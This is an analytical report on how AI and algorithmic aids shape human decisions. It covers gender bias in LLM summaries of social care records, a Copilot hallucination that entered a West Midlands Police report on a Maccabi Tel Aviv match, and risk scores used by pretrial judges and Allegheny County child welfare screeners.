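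Gemma left out things that were true of the women. Rickman searched all 29,616 summaries for diagnoses absent from the original notes and found only 18, so invented illnesses among the men cannot explain the gap. A reviewer looking for hallucinations would have passed nearly all of these summaries.

The older models instead included different facts for men and women. BART wrote in one woman's summary that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", but left this out for a man whose record was otherwise identical. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, a difference that could be due to chance. Rickman points out that even one such sentence could affect how a social worker treats that woman.

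### Whether the difference is more than noise

LLMs are partly random, so two summaries of the same note will differ. *Compared to What?* (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 clinical vignettes and found that the model's answer changed 14.9% of the time. Neutral changes to the wording altered 14.1% of answers, so the first figure alone would overstate the effect of gender. A difference between a single pair of summaries, such as the 84-year-old's, is therefore weak evidence of gender bias.

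This objection does little to weaken Rickman's main result, because he looked for differences in a consistent direction and random variation favours neither gender. He also repeated the test on about 400 synthetic notes and found the same pattern of differences for Gemma and again none for Llama 3. A comparison like the one in *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) would have been useful. That audit of LLMs that sort emergency patients by urgency also swaps one woman's name for another's, which shows how much the output changes when nothing relevant has changed.

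The finding of no gender bias in Llama 3's summaries of care records may not apply to other material. Rickman mentions other research that found more bias when the model summarised Wikipedia content.

### Newer models

Both 2024 models were small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, and far more capable ones have since replaced them. Nobody seems to have repeated Rickman's test on the replacements. Newer evidence from related tasks gives no reason to think the problem has gone away.

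In the closest study, *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had LLMs summarise 154 interviews in which Americans told their life stories. In one comparison, they changed only whether the model was told the speaker's race and gender, then looked at which themes it picked out. They found race and gender bias, including stereotypes against men who express emotion. One summary reduced a man's life to addiction and left out his early success at school.

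Other researchers have tested diagnosis instead of summaries. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) concludes that current LLMs have stable sex biases that differ from model to model. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* swapped the gender in 50 real patient notes and found that the diagnostic accuracy of GPT-4o, the model behind the asylum tools, differed between men and women. Tests like these can miss bias in the wording. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a model can give the same final answer for two patients and still add an assumption about one patient's lifestyle or pain, which affects how a clinician sees the case.

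### What English councils use

More than half of England's local authorities use LLMs to support social workers, according to LSE, but it is unclear which models they use. The most visible product, Beam's Magic Notes, records a meeting and produces a transcript, a summary and suggested actions. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that 85 UK councils use it.

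A few councils have published details of the AI tools they use. In its December 2025 transparency record for Magic Notes, Newcastle City Council names OpenAI as the maker of the model that writes the summaries but does not give the version. When Suffolk County Council answered a freedom of information request, it was piloting Magic Notes and a rival, Formflow, and had Microsoft's Copilot available for general use. Bath and North East Somerset Council uses Magic Notes in social care and Copilot for tasks that include summarising information.

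Rickman tested no OpenAI model, so his results, including the finding of no gender bias in Llama 3, do not show whether Newcastle's summaries are biased. Outside suppliers manage the models, and test results for this year's version might not apply to the next.

Magic Notes also does a different job from the one Rickman tested, since it summarises a conversation the social worker has just had. She can correct the draft from memory, and Newcastle City Council requires her to review it before she copies it into the case system. There is some evidence that social workers catch mistakes. In an evaluation that Beam commissioned, two researchers at the Alan Turing Institute studied 91 staff in three councils. Community Care reports that these staff found inaccuracies and assumptions in the summaries and sometimes spent a long time editing them.

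In the working-paper version of his study, Rickman expects summaries to be most useful to people who do not know the case, such as a manager deciding how to allocate it or a worker who has just taken it over. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied the roll-out of AI transcription tools in social work and called councils' approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*.

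### Whether biased advice changes decisions

Rickman measured only the text of the summaries and did not give them to anyone who allocates care, so it is unknown whether the women would have received less care. This would be easy to test by having half of a group of care managers read the male version of a summary and half the female version, then asking each how urgent the case was and how many hours of care it needed. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this, for gender or any other characteristic.

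The nearest substitute is *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), an experiment on biased advice. The researchers recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether each man was white or African-American, and whether the text identified him as Muslim.

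One group received no advice, and the others received advice from a language model. For some of these groups, the researchers had trained the model to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Participants received the advice either as an instruction, with the model recommending that they call for police help, or as a description, with the model only flagging the call for risk of violence.

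The results are odds ratios, where 1 means participants were equally likely to call the police for white and African-American men. If they would call the police for 30 in 100 white men, a ratio of 1.54 means they would do so for about 40 in 100 African-American men.

| Odds ratio for calling the police | No advice | Biased instruction | Biased description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American vs white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
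| Clinicians: Muslim vs religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts: African-American vs white | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts: Muslim vs religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four ratios for biased instructions differ significantly from 1. People who showed no measurable bias on their own made biased decisions when a biased system gave them instructions, and clinical training did not clearly protect against this.

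The finding about descriptions is uncertain because that group had only 79 clinicians. The true ratio for African-American men could plausibly be as high as 1.65, so the experiment does not rule out a sizeable racial bias. Hammaad Adam himself says in MIT's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* that changing the presentation can limit the harm but will not necessarily eliminate it.

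Descriptions also seem to have worked partly because they had little influence. Non-experts did not significantly follow the flags even when the model was unbiased. Clinicians, however, followed the unbiased flags and ignored the biased ones, as one would want. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have ignored the biased flags because the biased model called for the police implausibly often. If so, they might have followed a biased model that shifted its flags from white men to African-American men without raising the total.

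A summary that describes without instructing is not necessarily safe. Every participant in this experiment had the same account of the call to read and could disregard the flag. A manager who reads only Gemma's summary of Mrs Smith has no other account to check it against, and the bias is in the description itself. She may be worse off than the participants who received instructions.

### Why one summary cannot reveal the bias

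Suppose this manager decides that Mrs Smith can wait because the summary describes her as "independent". Every statement in the summary may be true, but it is still biased, because a man with the same notes would have seemed to need more care. Nobody produces the man's summary, so the manager cannot compare the two.

Long experience with the system would not help a user much in noticing that it describes men and women differently. Gemma used the word "complex" 167 times in 3,702 summaries about men and 105 times in the same number about women. In 50 summaries of each, a user would see the word about twice for men and once for women. They would need to read roughly 2,000 of each, counting the uses, to have a good chance of telling the difference from luck. Even then, the difference might arise because the men in those records really had more complex conditions.

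Mrs Smith would benefit if the manager read her full notes. A manager who found the chest infection there would take it into account, even if she didn't realise that its omission from the summary had to do with gender. But the manager has no particular reason to read the full notes in this case.

She also cannot correct for the bias by assuming that every woman is a little worse off than she sounds. That would be unfair to men if the council used Llama 3, and the direction of an untested model's bias is hard to guess. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, the LLMs' odds of diagnosing depression were about half as high for female patients as for male patients, whereas human clinicians reportedly overdiagnose it in women.

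Even people who see the comparison may explain the difference away. Alexander (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, asked 500 people which biased decisions by AI agents most deserved further review. Participants often took a difference between groups to be a real trait of those groups and used their own stereotypes to judge whether it seemed plausible. A manager who learned that women's summaries mention fewer illnesses might well conclude that the women are healthier.

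The supplier, the council or a regulator therefore has to do the check, because they can run the same record through the system twice. Rickman has published his code for this purpose and wants regulators to make such measurements mandatory. Newcastle City Council recognises a risk of unfair outcomes in its transparency record, particularly for people with strong accents. Its safeguards are Beam's reported transcription accuracy of 98%, tested templates, and a requirement that staff check every output. The council mentions no comparison by gender in the record, and staff cannot make one by checking outputs one at a time.

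## An invented football match in a police intelligence report

In October 2025, West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, wrote a report on the risks of a football match that Aston Villa, a Birmingham club, was about to host against Maccabi Tel Aviv, from Israel. The force wrote that Maccabi had last played in Britain on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United. Microsoft's Copilot had hallucinated that match, and anyone could have found the mistake by looking it up.

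The dates do not support the conclusion that a hallucination got Maccabi's supporters banned from the Villa match.

### The order of events

Birmingham City Council was formally responsible for the decision because it issues the stadium's safety certificate. It took advice from its Safety Advisory Group, a panel that includes the council, the police and event organisers. Two inquiries established most of what happened next. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), by the chief inspector of constabulary, Sir Andy Cooke, gave the Home Secretary preliminary findings in January. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), by MPs on the Home Affairs Committee, followed in February.

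The police first planned to let the away fans in. On 1 October, an officer held a video call with Dutch commanders about the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. The force changed its mind after that call and after reading official Dutch reports. It briefed the group on 7 October and the next day asked it to review whether away fans should attend. The chair replied that there had been "challenge" to the idea and asked for a clearer rationale. On 10 October, the force sent a letter that exaggerated what Maccabi's fans had done in Amsterdam. On 16 October, the group advised Villa to give Maccabi's fans no tickets.

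The Prime Minister called this the wrong decision, and the group arranged to reconsider it on 24 October. The chair asked the force for a written report and promised "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The invented match appears in that report. The ban stayed in place, and the teams played on 6 November without Maccabi's supporters.

### Who could have checked the match

The staff member who got the claim from Copilot was best placed to stop it. On 26 August 2026, the police complaints body, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), said it was investigating an allegation that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. The Home Affairs Committee saw evidence suggesting that nobody had authorised the use of Copilot, which would have given the staff member a reason not to mention it.

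The force also has a dedicated intelligence structure whose functions include validating material like this, but Cooke found that some of the report's contents had never passed through it. The officer in charge of intelligence for the match took no part in preparing the report. The silver commander, who runs the tactical side of a police operation, wrote it, and someone at the most senior level of the force approved it.

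Any officer who believed the West Ham match was real had good reason to ask about it. If Maccabi's fans had visited London two years earlier, their behaviour there would have been at least as useful a guide to Birmingham as their behaviour in Amsterdam. One call to the Metropolitan Police would have exposed the mistake, but neither inquiry mentions such a call. This suggests that by late October the officers were collecting support for a decision and no longer trying to find out how risky the fans were.

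A national football policing unit did review the force's intelligence, but its review is dated 21 October, two days before the report.

The Home Affairs Committee criticised the group's members for not challenging the police enough, since the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. Cooke was more sympathetic and thought the force had argued so strongly for a ban that the members had "little or no option" but to accept it. The chair told the force that its information must be "robust" and asked for a better justification, but did not ask for the source of each claim. The force answered with a letter and a report, which contain nearly all the errors that Cooke lists, while he found its spoken briefings on 7 and 16 October largely accurate about Amsterdam. Asking for more detail without asking for its sources seems to have led to more errors.

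The group therefore had the authority to reject the briefing but lacked the information it needed to do so. Afterwards, it was hard to say who had decided on the ban. The region's elected police commissioner told MPs that it was "not a decision of West Midlands Police". But in Birmingham City Council's *Statement regarding Home Affairs Committee report* (2026), the council's leader agreed with the MPs that the police had been the "key drivers" of the ban.

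Somebody leaked the report, and in late November *The Sunday Times* asked the Dutch police about it, who did not recognise parts of the account. The force should have checked the claims with the Dutch police a month earlier.

### How the claim lost its origin

The staff member saw the West Ham match in a chatbot's answer, but the group received it as a police statement, in a report that also contained genuine intelligence. The group's members would have judged the claim by the force's reputation, and they had no way of knowing that the force had repeated Copilot's answer under its own name without adding anything to it.

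The members did not know that they were relying on a machine, so this is not automation bias in the usual sense. Training them in the weaknesses of AI would have done little good. An asylum caseworker at least knows that an LLM wrote the summary she is reading.

People can lose track of where a claim came from without using AI. The Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 officers in Amsterdam. They also said they had mentioned to the British officer that they understood 5,000 had been on duty in Paris for a match involving Israel's national team. The force's records of the briefing and its letter of 10 October give about 2,000 for Amsterdam, but its report two weeks later gave 5,000. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later told MPs that this figure was a "professional assumption". Nobody can settle what the Dutch commanders said, because the officer on the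 call threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email.

AI does make the problem worse in one way. An inspector can question the Dutch commanders again, as Cooke's team did, but questioning a chatbot again is much less useful. Thorne, a lecturer in computing, points out in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* that an AI system may also make up its explanation of how it reached an answer. Thorne also describes the invented match as one between Villa and Maccabi, which shows how easily a detail changes in the retelling.

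### The chief constable's denials

MPs asked Guildford about the match on 1 December. He said that it came from "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used an AI search. On 6 January 2026, he told them that the force did not use AI, that it had "got to the bottom of" the matter, and that the match came from a Google search. On 12 January, he wrote to the committee to correct this, saying that the match came from Copilot and that he had learned this while the force was responding to Cooke's inspection.

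Guildford had given Cooke the same denial. Another interviewee from the force told the inspectors that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination".

The Home Affairs Committee concluded that Guildford had not misled it intentionally. People inside the force knew about Copilot by 6 January but had not told him. The MPs still criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", since they had asked him about AI five weeks earlier. Their criticism seems fair. The episode also shows how thoroughly the origin of the claim had been lost, because Guildford could require anyone in the force to tell him where the sentence came from and still had the wrong answer after five weeks.

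### Confirmation bias and the other errors

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report, and the invented match is only the first.

| What the force wrote | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham in 2023 | No such match took place |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
| Over 200 fans had links to the Israeli military | The force merged several sources and wrongly stated the result as fact |
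| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver, and some vehicles were damaged |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
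| Several officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The other seven errors all make the disorder, or the part Maccabi's fans played in it, look worse than it was. If the mistakes were merely careless, some would probably have made it look better. Cooke concluded that the force had shown confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and accept evidence that supports what one already believes.

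He saw the same pattern in whom the force consulted. It spoke to the Dutch police but apparently not to forces in countries where Maccabi had played more recently, including Greece and Denmark. The Home Secretary said that the matches there had gone more peacefully (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The force consulted local Jewish representatives only after it had recommended the ban. The Home Affairs Committee added that the force had played down the danger to the visitors, despite having intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves".

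The claim about the river is the most revealing because the force had already gone through the Dutch reports that contradict it. An officer who doubted the claim could have checked it without calling anyone, but apparently no one doubted it. People tend to check claims that surprise them, and these officers already thought the fans were violent. Requiring a person to verify an AI's output offers little protection if they only verify the parts they disagree with.

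Copilot may have contributed more than the invented match. Cooke traced only that error to it, but the Home Affairs Committee later saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. The MPs did not say which claims or publish the query, so it is impossible to tell whether someone asked a leading question. Officers chose to use the answers and to leave out evidence on the other side. Confirmation bias explains most of the list, and Copilot supplied material that fit what officers already believed.

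Neither inquiry found evidence that antisemitism motivated the force. The MPs could not rule out political influence on the group, whose members included councillors who had campaigned against the match.

### Whether the match changed the decision

The decision would almost certainly have been the same without the invented match, and nothing in the two inquiries shows otherwise. The group decided on 16 October and received the report containing the match a week later. Cooke thinks the report's inaccuracies must already have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban, but he gives no date for the Copilot search. Even if the search came before the recommendation, the "tipping point" for the force was what it believed about Amsterdam. The sentence about West Ham, as Cooke quotes it, does not allege any trouble.

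The IOPC says the briefing of 24 October "underpinned" the ban, but that can be true only of the decision to keep it. It is less certain what that decision would have been without the briefing's errors. The force's case would have been just as strong without the West Ham sentence, but much weaker if all eight errors had been removed. There would still have been real disorder in Amsterdam and a real threat in Birmingham, and Cooke accepted that the match was high-risk.

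The AI-sourced claims about Amsterdam are more likely to have mattered, because the Home Affairs Committee says some of them were in the letter the chair received six days before the decision. They may have helped persuade the group, but they probably did not lead the force to prefer a ban, since the national football policing unit was already telling the Home Office on 8 October that it expected one.

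### Consequences

The Home Secretary said on 14 January that she had lost confidence in Guildford, and he retired two days later. The Independent's *Ex-West Midlands Police chief could still face conduct probe despite retirement* reported that he blamed a "political and media frenzy" and was expected to receive his full pension.

His temporary replacement, Scott Green, accepted Cooke's findings in full. *West Midlands Police Halts Copilot and Unveils Operation Strive After Fan‑Ban Failings*, from the news digest Particle.news, reports that the force suspended its use of Copilot. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) describes the measure more narrowly, as a bar on AI in similar intelligence work. Neither version of the measure would necessarily have prevented the mistake, because the staff member seems to have used Copilot without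 permission.

The IOPC is investigating five people. It sees an indication that Guildford, a senior officer and the staff member may have committed gross misconduct, and is investigating two other senior officers for possible misconduct. It has not yet decided whether any of them has a case to answer. HMICFRS's later report on the force's general work, *West Midlands Police makes improvements in the service provided to the public*, graded the force good in one area and adequate in seven, despite "unexpected leadership changes".

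The inspectorate's full report on safety advisory groups came out in September 2026. According to Police Professional, it recommends that chief constables put robust quality checks around any intelligence product made with AI. It also calls for new guidance telling members of these groups to declare any use of AI and to treat AI-generated material as always needing human verification. A declaration would have told the Birmingham group the most important fact about the West Ham match, which was that it came from Copilot. However, the officers presenting the report could have declared this only if the staff member had told them.

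## Risk scores for judges and child welfare screeners

Unlike the Birmingham group, which did not know that a chatbot had supplied part of its briefing, judges and child welfare screeners know that a risk score comes from a formula. They also have other information about the person, and they often depart from the score. It is harder to tell whether they do so in the right cases, because the score is a forecast and their decision can prevent anyone from learning whether it was right.

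### The Public Safety Assessment

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides the terms on which the person may go free until trial. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) gives judges a simple statistical score for this decision, and is much closer to a points table than to an LLM. A fixed formula uses nine facts about the person's age and criminal history, and leaves out race and gender. It rates the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime on separate six-level scales, and adds a yes/no flag for new violent crime. A second formula combines these ratings with local considerations, such as the court's resources, to recommend what the judge should do.

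In Dane County, Wisconsin, the recommendation is either a signature bond, which lets the person go without paying anything, or cash bail, which requires a deposit. Some people pay the cash bail and avoid jail.

The first randomised trial of the PSA took place in Dane County. The court showed the PSA in some cases and hid it in others over 30 months between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). The fullest analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The judge saw the score in some of these cases, chosen at random. A Harvard Gazette news article about the work, also titled *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), describes it as the track record of one judge.

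### Mistakes that nobody can see

A mistake is on record if the judge gives someone a signature bond and the police arrest him again, but if the judge sets cash bail, nobody knows whether the person would have behaved well on a signature bond. Because of this gap, which statisticians call the selective labels problem, the trial cannot measure the judge's accuracy, with or without the score. It can still show whether the score changed that accuracy.

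Let *N* be the share of people who would not offend on a signature bond. Some of them get a signature bond, which is correct, and the others get cash bail, which is needless. Call these shares *R* and *B*, so that *N* = *R* + *B*. The court's records show *R* but not *N* or *B*. However, chance decided which cases came with a score, so *N* is the same in both groups apart from random variation. When we subtract one group's needless bail from the other's, it cancels:

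*B*(with score) − *B*(without) = [*N* − *R*(with score)] − [*N* − *R*(without)] = *R*(without) − *R*(with score).

An invented example with 1,000 people in each group shows this with numbers.

| | Without score | With score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no offence (on record) | 600 | 620 |
| Signature bond, then an offence (on record) | 150 | 140 |
| Needless cash bail, if 750 would not offend | 150 | 130 |
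| Needless cash bail, if 800 would not offend | 200 | 180 |

We can't tell which of the last two rows is true, but in both, the score prevents 20 needless bails and 10 missed offences per 1,000 cases. The judge therefore makes 30 fewer mistakes.

The method works only if the score affects the defendant through the judge's decision alone. It would fail if judges told defendants their scores and the defendants behaved differently as a result. The method also assumes that a score in one case does not influence the judge in the next. This assumption could fail because a judge may learn from the scores what to look for and apply the lesson to cases without one, and the trial would then understate the score's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this less likely.

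They also count cash bail as correct whenever the person would have offended if released on a signature bond, even if bail would not have prevented the offense. A judge who cares about prevention might score the same decisions differently.

### What the judge did with the score

The researchers published how often the judge's decision matched the formula's recommendation, and the table below recalculates their counts as rates.

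| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge set cash bail where the formula recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Judge gave a signature bond where the formula recommended it | 85% | 89% |

The score raised the judge's agreement with the recommendations by 5.6 percentage points. It changed who got cash bail more than it changed how many people got it. But the judge still went against nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail.

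Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the score did not significantly change total mistakes, missed offences or needless bail for any of the three risks that the PSA measures. They describe the estimates as relatively precise, but seeing the score produced a net shift of about one decision in 18, which left little room for a large effect in either direction. They also found no sign that seeing the score helped the judge override the formula more accurately, either in cases where it recommended cash bail or in cases where it did not.

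No group in the trial let the formula decide alone, but the researchers could still compare it with the judge. When the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases also cancel out. In the cases where the score was hidden from the judge, the judge gave a signature bond to 195 people for whom the formula recommended cash bail, and the records show how they behaved. The judge also set cash bail for 89 people for whom the formula recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how they would have behaved with one. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the result under the best and the worst assumptions for the formula. Even under the best assumptions, the formula alone would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did. For new violent crime, it would also have made more mistakes overall.

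Whether the judge is better than the formula depends partly on how bad needless bail is. For violent crime, the judge is clearly preferable if needless bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed crime. For missed court dates, the threshold is 1.63 times as bad as a missed appearance. Below those thresholds the data don't show which is better, and no weighting the researchers tried clearly favoured the formula. They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an LLM from 2024, and it too would have imposed more needless bail than the judge. This result is weak evidence about newer models, but any model limited to these inputs would have less information than a judge who has the person in court.

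The judge's freedom to override was therefore valuable, because binding recommendations would have required cash from more people who didn't need to pay it, particularly among non-white arrestees. But frequent overrides don't prove that human control is effective. This judge rejected many recommendations and was about as accurate as with no briefing. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that the court would do best to show the score only when nearly all the risk factors are high, and that even this would prevent only about one mistake in 100 cases.

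In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the score made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men rated as risky. The PSA does not use gender, so such a difference would have to come from how the judge reacted to the score. The researchers found no substantial effect on racial differences.

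All of this comes from interim data on one judge in one county, although Ben-Michael and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in PNAS in September 2025. But the main result is not unusual. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on AI in judicial decisions and concluded that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial release and sentencing.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

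Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses a more complex score to decide which families to investigate. State law requires an investigation when a report alleges child abuse. Most reports allege neglect instead, and for those a screener decides whether to send an investigator. Screeners call sending an investigator "screening in" a referral, and they do it in about 45% of the cases where they have a choice.

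Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given screeners a score from 1 to 20. It draws on county records about everyone in the referral, including earlier referrals, court cases and time in jail, and does not use race. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan explain in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that the model predicts whether a court will remove the child from home within two years. On its website, the county describes the score less exactly, as the likelihood that a child will experience harm in that time. Officials decide whether to remove a child, so a model trained on removals may learn patterns in their decisions as well as the danger to children.

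If the score is above 17 and a child in the family is 16 or younger, the tool shows the screener a high-risk notice instead of the number, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation. If the score is below 11 and all the children are at least 12, the tool shows a low-risk notice that recommends no investigation, but the screener can order one without anyone's approval.

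Screeners had access to the same records before 2016, but the county gave them little guidance on using them and could not check whether they had looked. Screeners also never learned what happened to the families, whether or not they sent an investigator. They therefore had no more chance than the loan officer of discovering mistakes in their own judgments or, later, in the score.

### How screeners responded to wrong scores

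Some time after the launch, the county discovered that some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero, so a parent with a long record could appear to have none. The error in the score was usually small but sometimes large. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores for 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017 and compared them with what the screeners saw and did.

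The screeners clearly took the tool into account. They investigated as large a share of families as before, but chose different ones. Among referrals whose correct score called for the high-risk notice, they screened in 58% before the launch and 71% after it.

Screeners did well when the tool understated the risk. For displayed scores between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator in nearly 60% of cases where the correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. The investigators, who do not see the score, opened a case or provided services for more than half of the families they visited whose risk had been understated, compared with 15% of the others. Even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low, families who should have had the high-risk notice were about as likely to be investigated as families who had it.

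Screeners did less well when the tool overstated the risk. They and their supervisors screened in 57% of referrals where a high-risk notice was wrong, compared with 66% of all referrals with such a notice. At most levels of the score, screeners did not treat overstated cases very differently from correct ones. The need for a supervisor's approval and the fear of leaving a child in danger may each explain some of this.

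De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the result to what the screeners had besides the score:

- They heard or read the allegation itself, which the score did not include.
- They could open the county's records, where the entries that the tool had turned into zeros were still correct.
- They had learned to do the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records, and they had time to do so.

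Screeners could open the records themselves, which put them in a much better position than a manager who reads only an LLM's summary of a care file. The tool didn't explain its scores. If it had listed the inputs, a screener might have noticed the ones wrongly recorded as zero, or might have trusted the list and never opened the records.

The study has two limitations. First, some scores changed on recalculation because the records had changed since the call, for example when a different adult turned out to be the suspected perpetrator. If an investigation produced that information, investigated families would tend to get higher recalculated scores, and the screeners would look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the fault. Second, the results don't show that any screener noticed a wrong score, because a screener who judged the family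 on its record and paid little attention to a middling score would have done just as well.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) found in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that they disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to very high and very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm put too much weight on the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision. Wildeman found no principled resistance to the tool, so this is not simple algorithm aversion. But the caseworkers' objections apply to almost every case, so anyone who relies on them will reject good scores as easily as bad ones.

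### The tool today

The tool is still in use. In late October 2026, the county's official web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, described it as supporting screeners and their supervisors. The county has updated the model several times since the period of the fault. According to Allegheny County (2024), Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties also use decision aids of this type, while about two thirds of US states use some version of a risk checklist that staff fill in by hand.

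De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether screeners who joined after the launch would resist wrong scores as well as the experienced ones did. The question is more pressing now because anyone hired in the past ten years learned the job with the score on the screen.

An independent evaluation in 2019, quoted in MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports*, found that the tool made decisions more accurate for children whom screeners chose to investigate and may have made them slightly less accurate for the rest. A federal inquiry into whether the tool discriminates against disabled people has been open since 2022 without public findings, according to *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026). This source is an anonymous newsletter with a campaigning tone, so its account needs confirmation.

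### Overrides that reduce bias and overrides that add it

Before the tool launched, Allegheny's screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving a white child. Different circumstances explain part of this gap, but when Rittenhouse and colleagues calculated scores for these older referrals, they still found a gap of about 6 points between Black and white children with the same score. After the launch, both gaps narrowed by about 3 points. The racial gap in how often children were removed from home within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or 48%.

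The change was concentrated among high-risk referrals, where investigation is the default. Screeners had been less likely to investigate high-scoring white families than high-scoring Black ones, and the default left less room for this disparity. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found slightly fewer investigations of Black families and slightly more of white ones in early data, but did not consider the change significant.

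Richard Wexler, who campaigns for child protection reform, told MuckRock that such tools magnify bias. These results are evidence against that, at least for the choice of whom to investigate. But two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, belonged to the team that built the tool. Also, nobody assigned the tool at random, so *N* does not cancel as it does in Dane County. The researchers had to assume that, without the tool, the gap would have stayed on its previous course. For removals, they could check this assumption against abuse allegations, which are investigated whatever the score, and the results were similar.

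A trial by Grimon and Mills, which Rittenhouse and colleagues describe, provides better evidence on this point. Child protection workers at an agency outside Allegheny saw a risk score in randomly chosen cases, with no default attached. Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries, and it narrowed racial gaps in contact with the agency, mainly among low-risk children. Only 4% of the children in that agency's caseload were Black, so the result may not carry over to Allegheny, where about half of referrals involve a Black child.

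The screeners' discretion also reduced bias. Cheng and colleagues (2022) found a smaller racial gap in the screeners' decisions than in those the Allegheny tool would have made alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is purely theoretical, since the county never meant the tool to work alone, but it is still the relevant comparison for judging what the screeners contribute. The two findings are compatible because one compares screeners with and without the tool, while the other compares screeners who have the tool with the tool alone. Together they suggest that the screeners and the tool each corrected some of the other's bias.

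Judges in Kentucky, by contrast, often departed from the recommendation that came with the risk score. The state has scored defendants since 1976, and in 2011 it became one of the first to require judges to use a risk assessment before trial, as The Intercept (2020) reports. From June of that year, judges also received a recommendation not to set money bail for lower-risk defendants. The release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation, according to a report by the American Constitution Society (2018).

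The economist Alex Albright used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a score. Judges had the scores both before and after June 2011, and only defendants below a cut-off got the new recommendation. The recommendation told judges nothing about risk that the score hadn't already told them, so Albright argues that it changed their decisions by changing the consequences they would face for a mistake. When a released defendant commits a crime, everyone can see which judge released him, but no one can see when bail was unnecessary, so the judge faces no consequences for setting it. Following an official recommendation gives a judge some protection from blame if a released defendant commits a crime.

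Albright found that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. The formula treated the two groups alike, so the judges' overrides added a racial gap. The judges may have known something relevant that the score left out, but to explain the gap, it would have to differ by race among defendants with the same score.

Part of the gap in Kentucky could arise without any judge treating Black and white defendants differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues, summarising an earlier version of Albright's work, report that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. Suppose that one county has 90 white and 10 Black low-risk defendants and its judge follows 80% of the recommendations, while another has 50 of each and its judge follows 50%. Even if each judge treats both groups alike, 69% of the white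 defendants across both counties get the lenient decision that the formula recommended for all of them, compared with 55% of the Black defendants.

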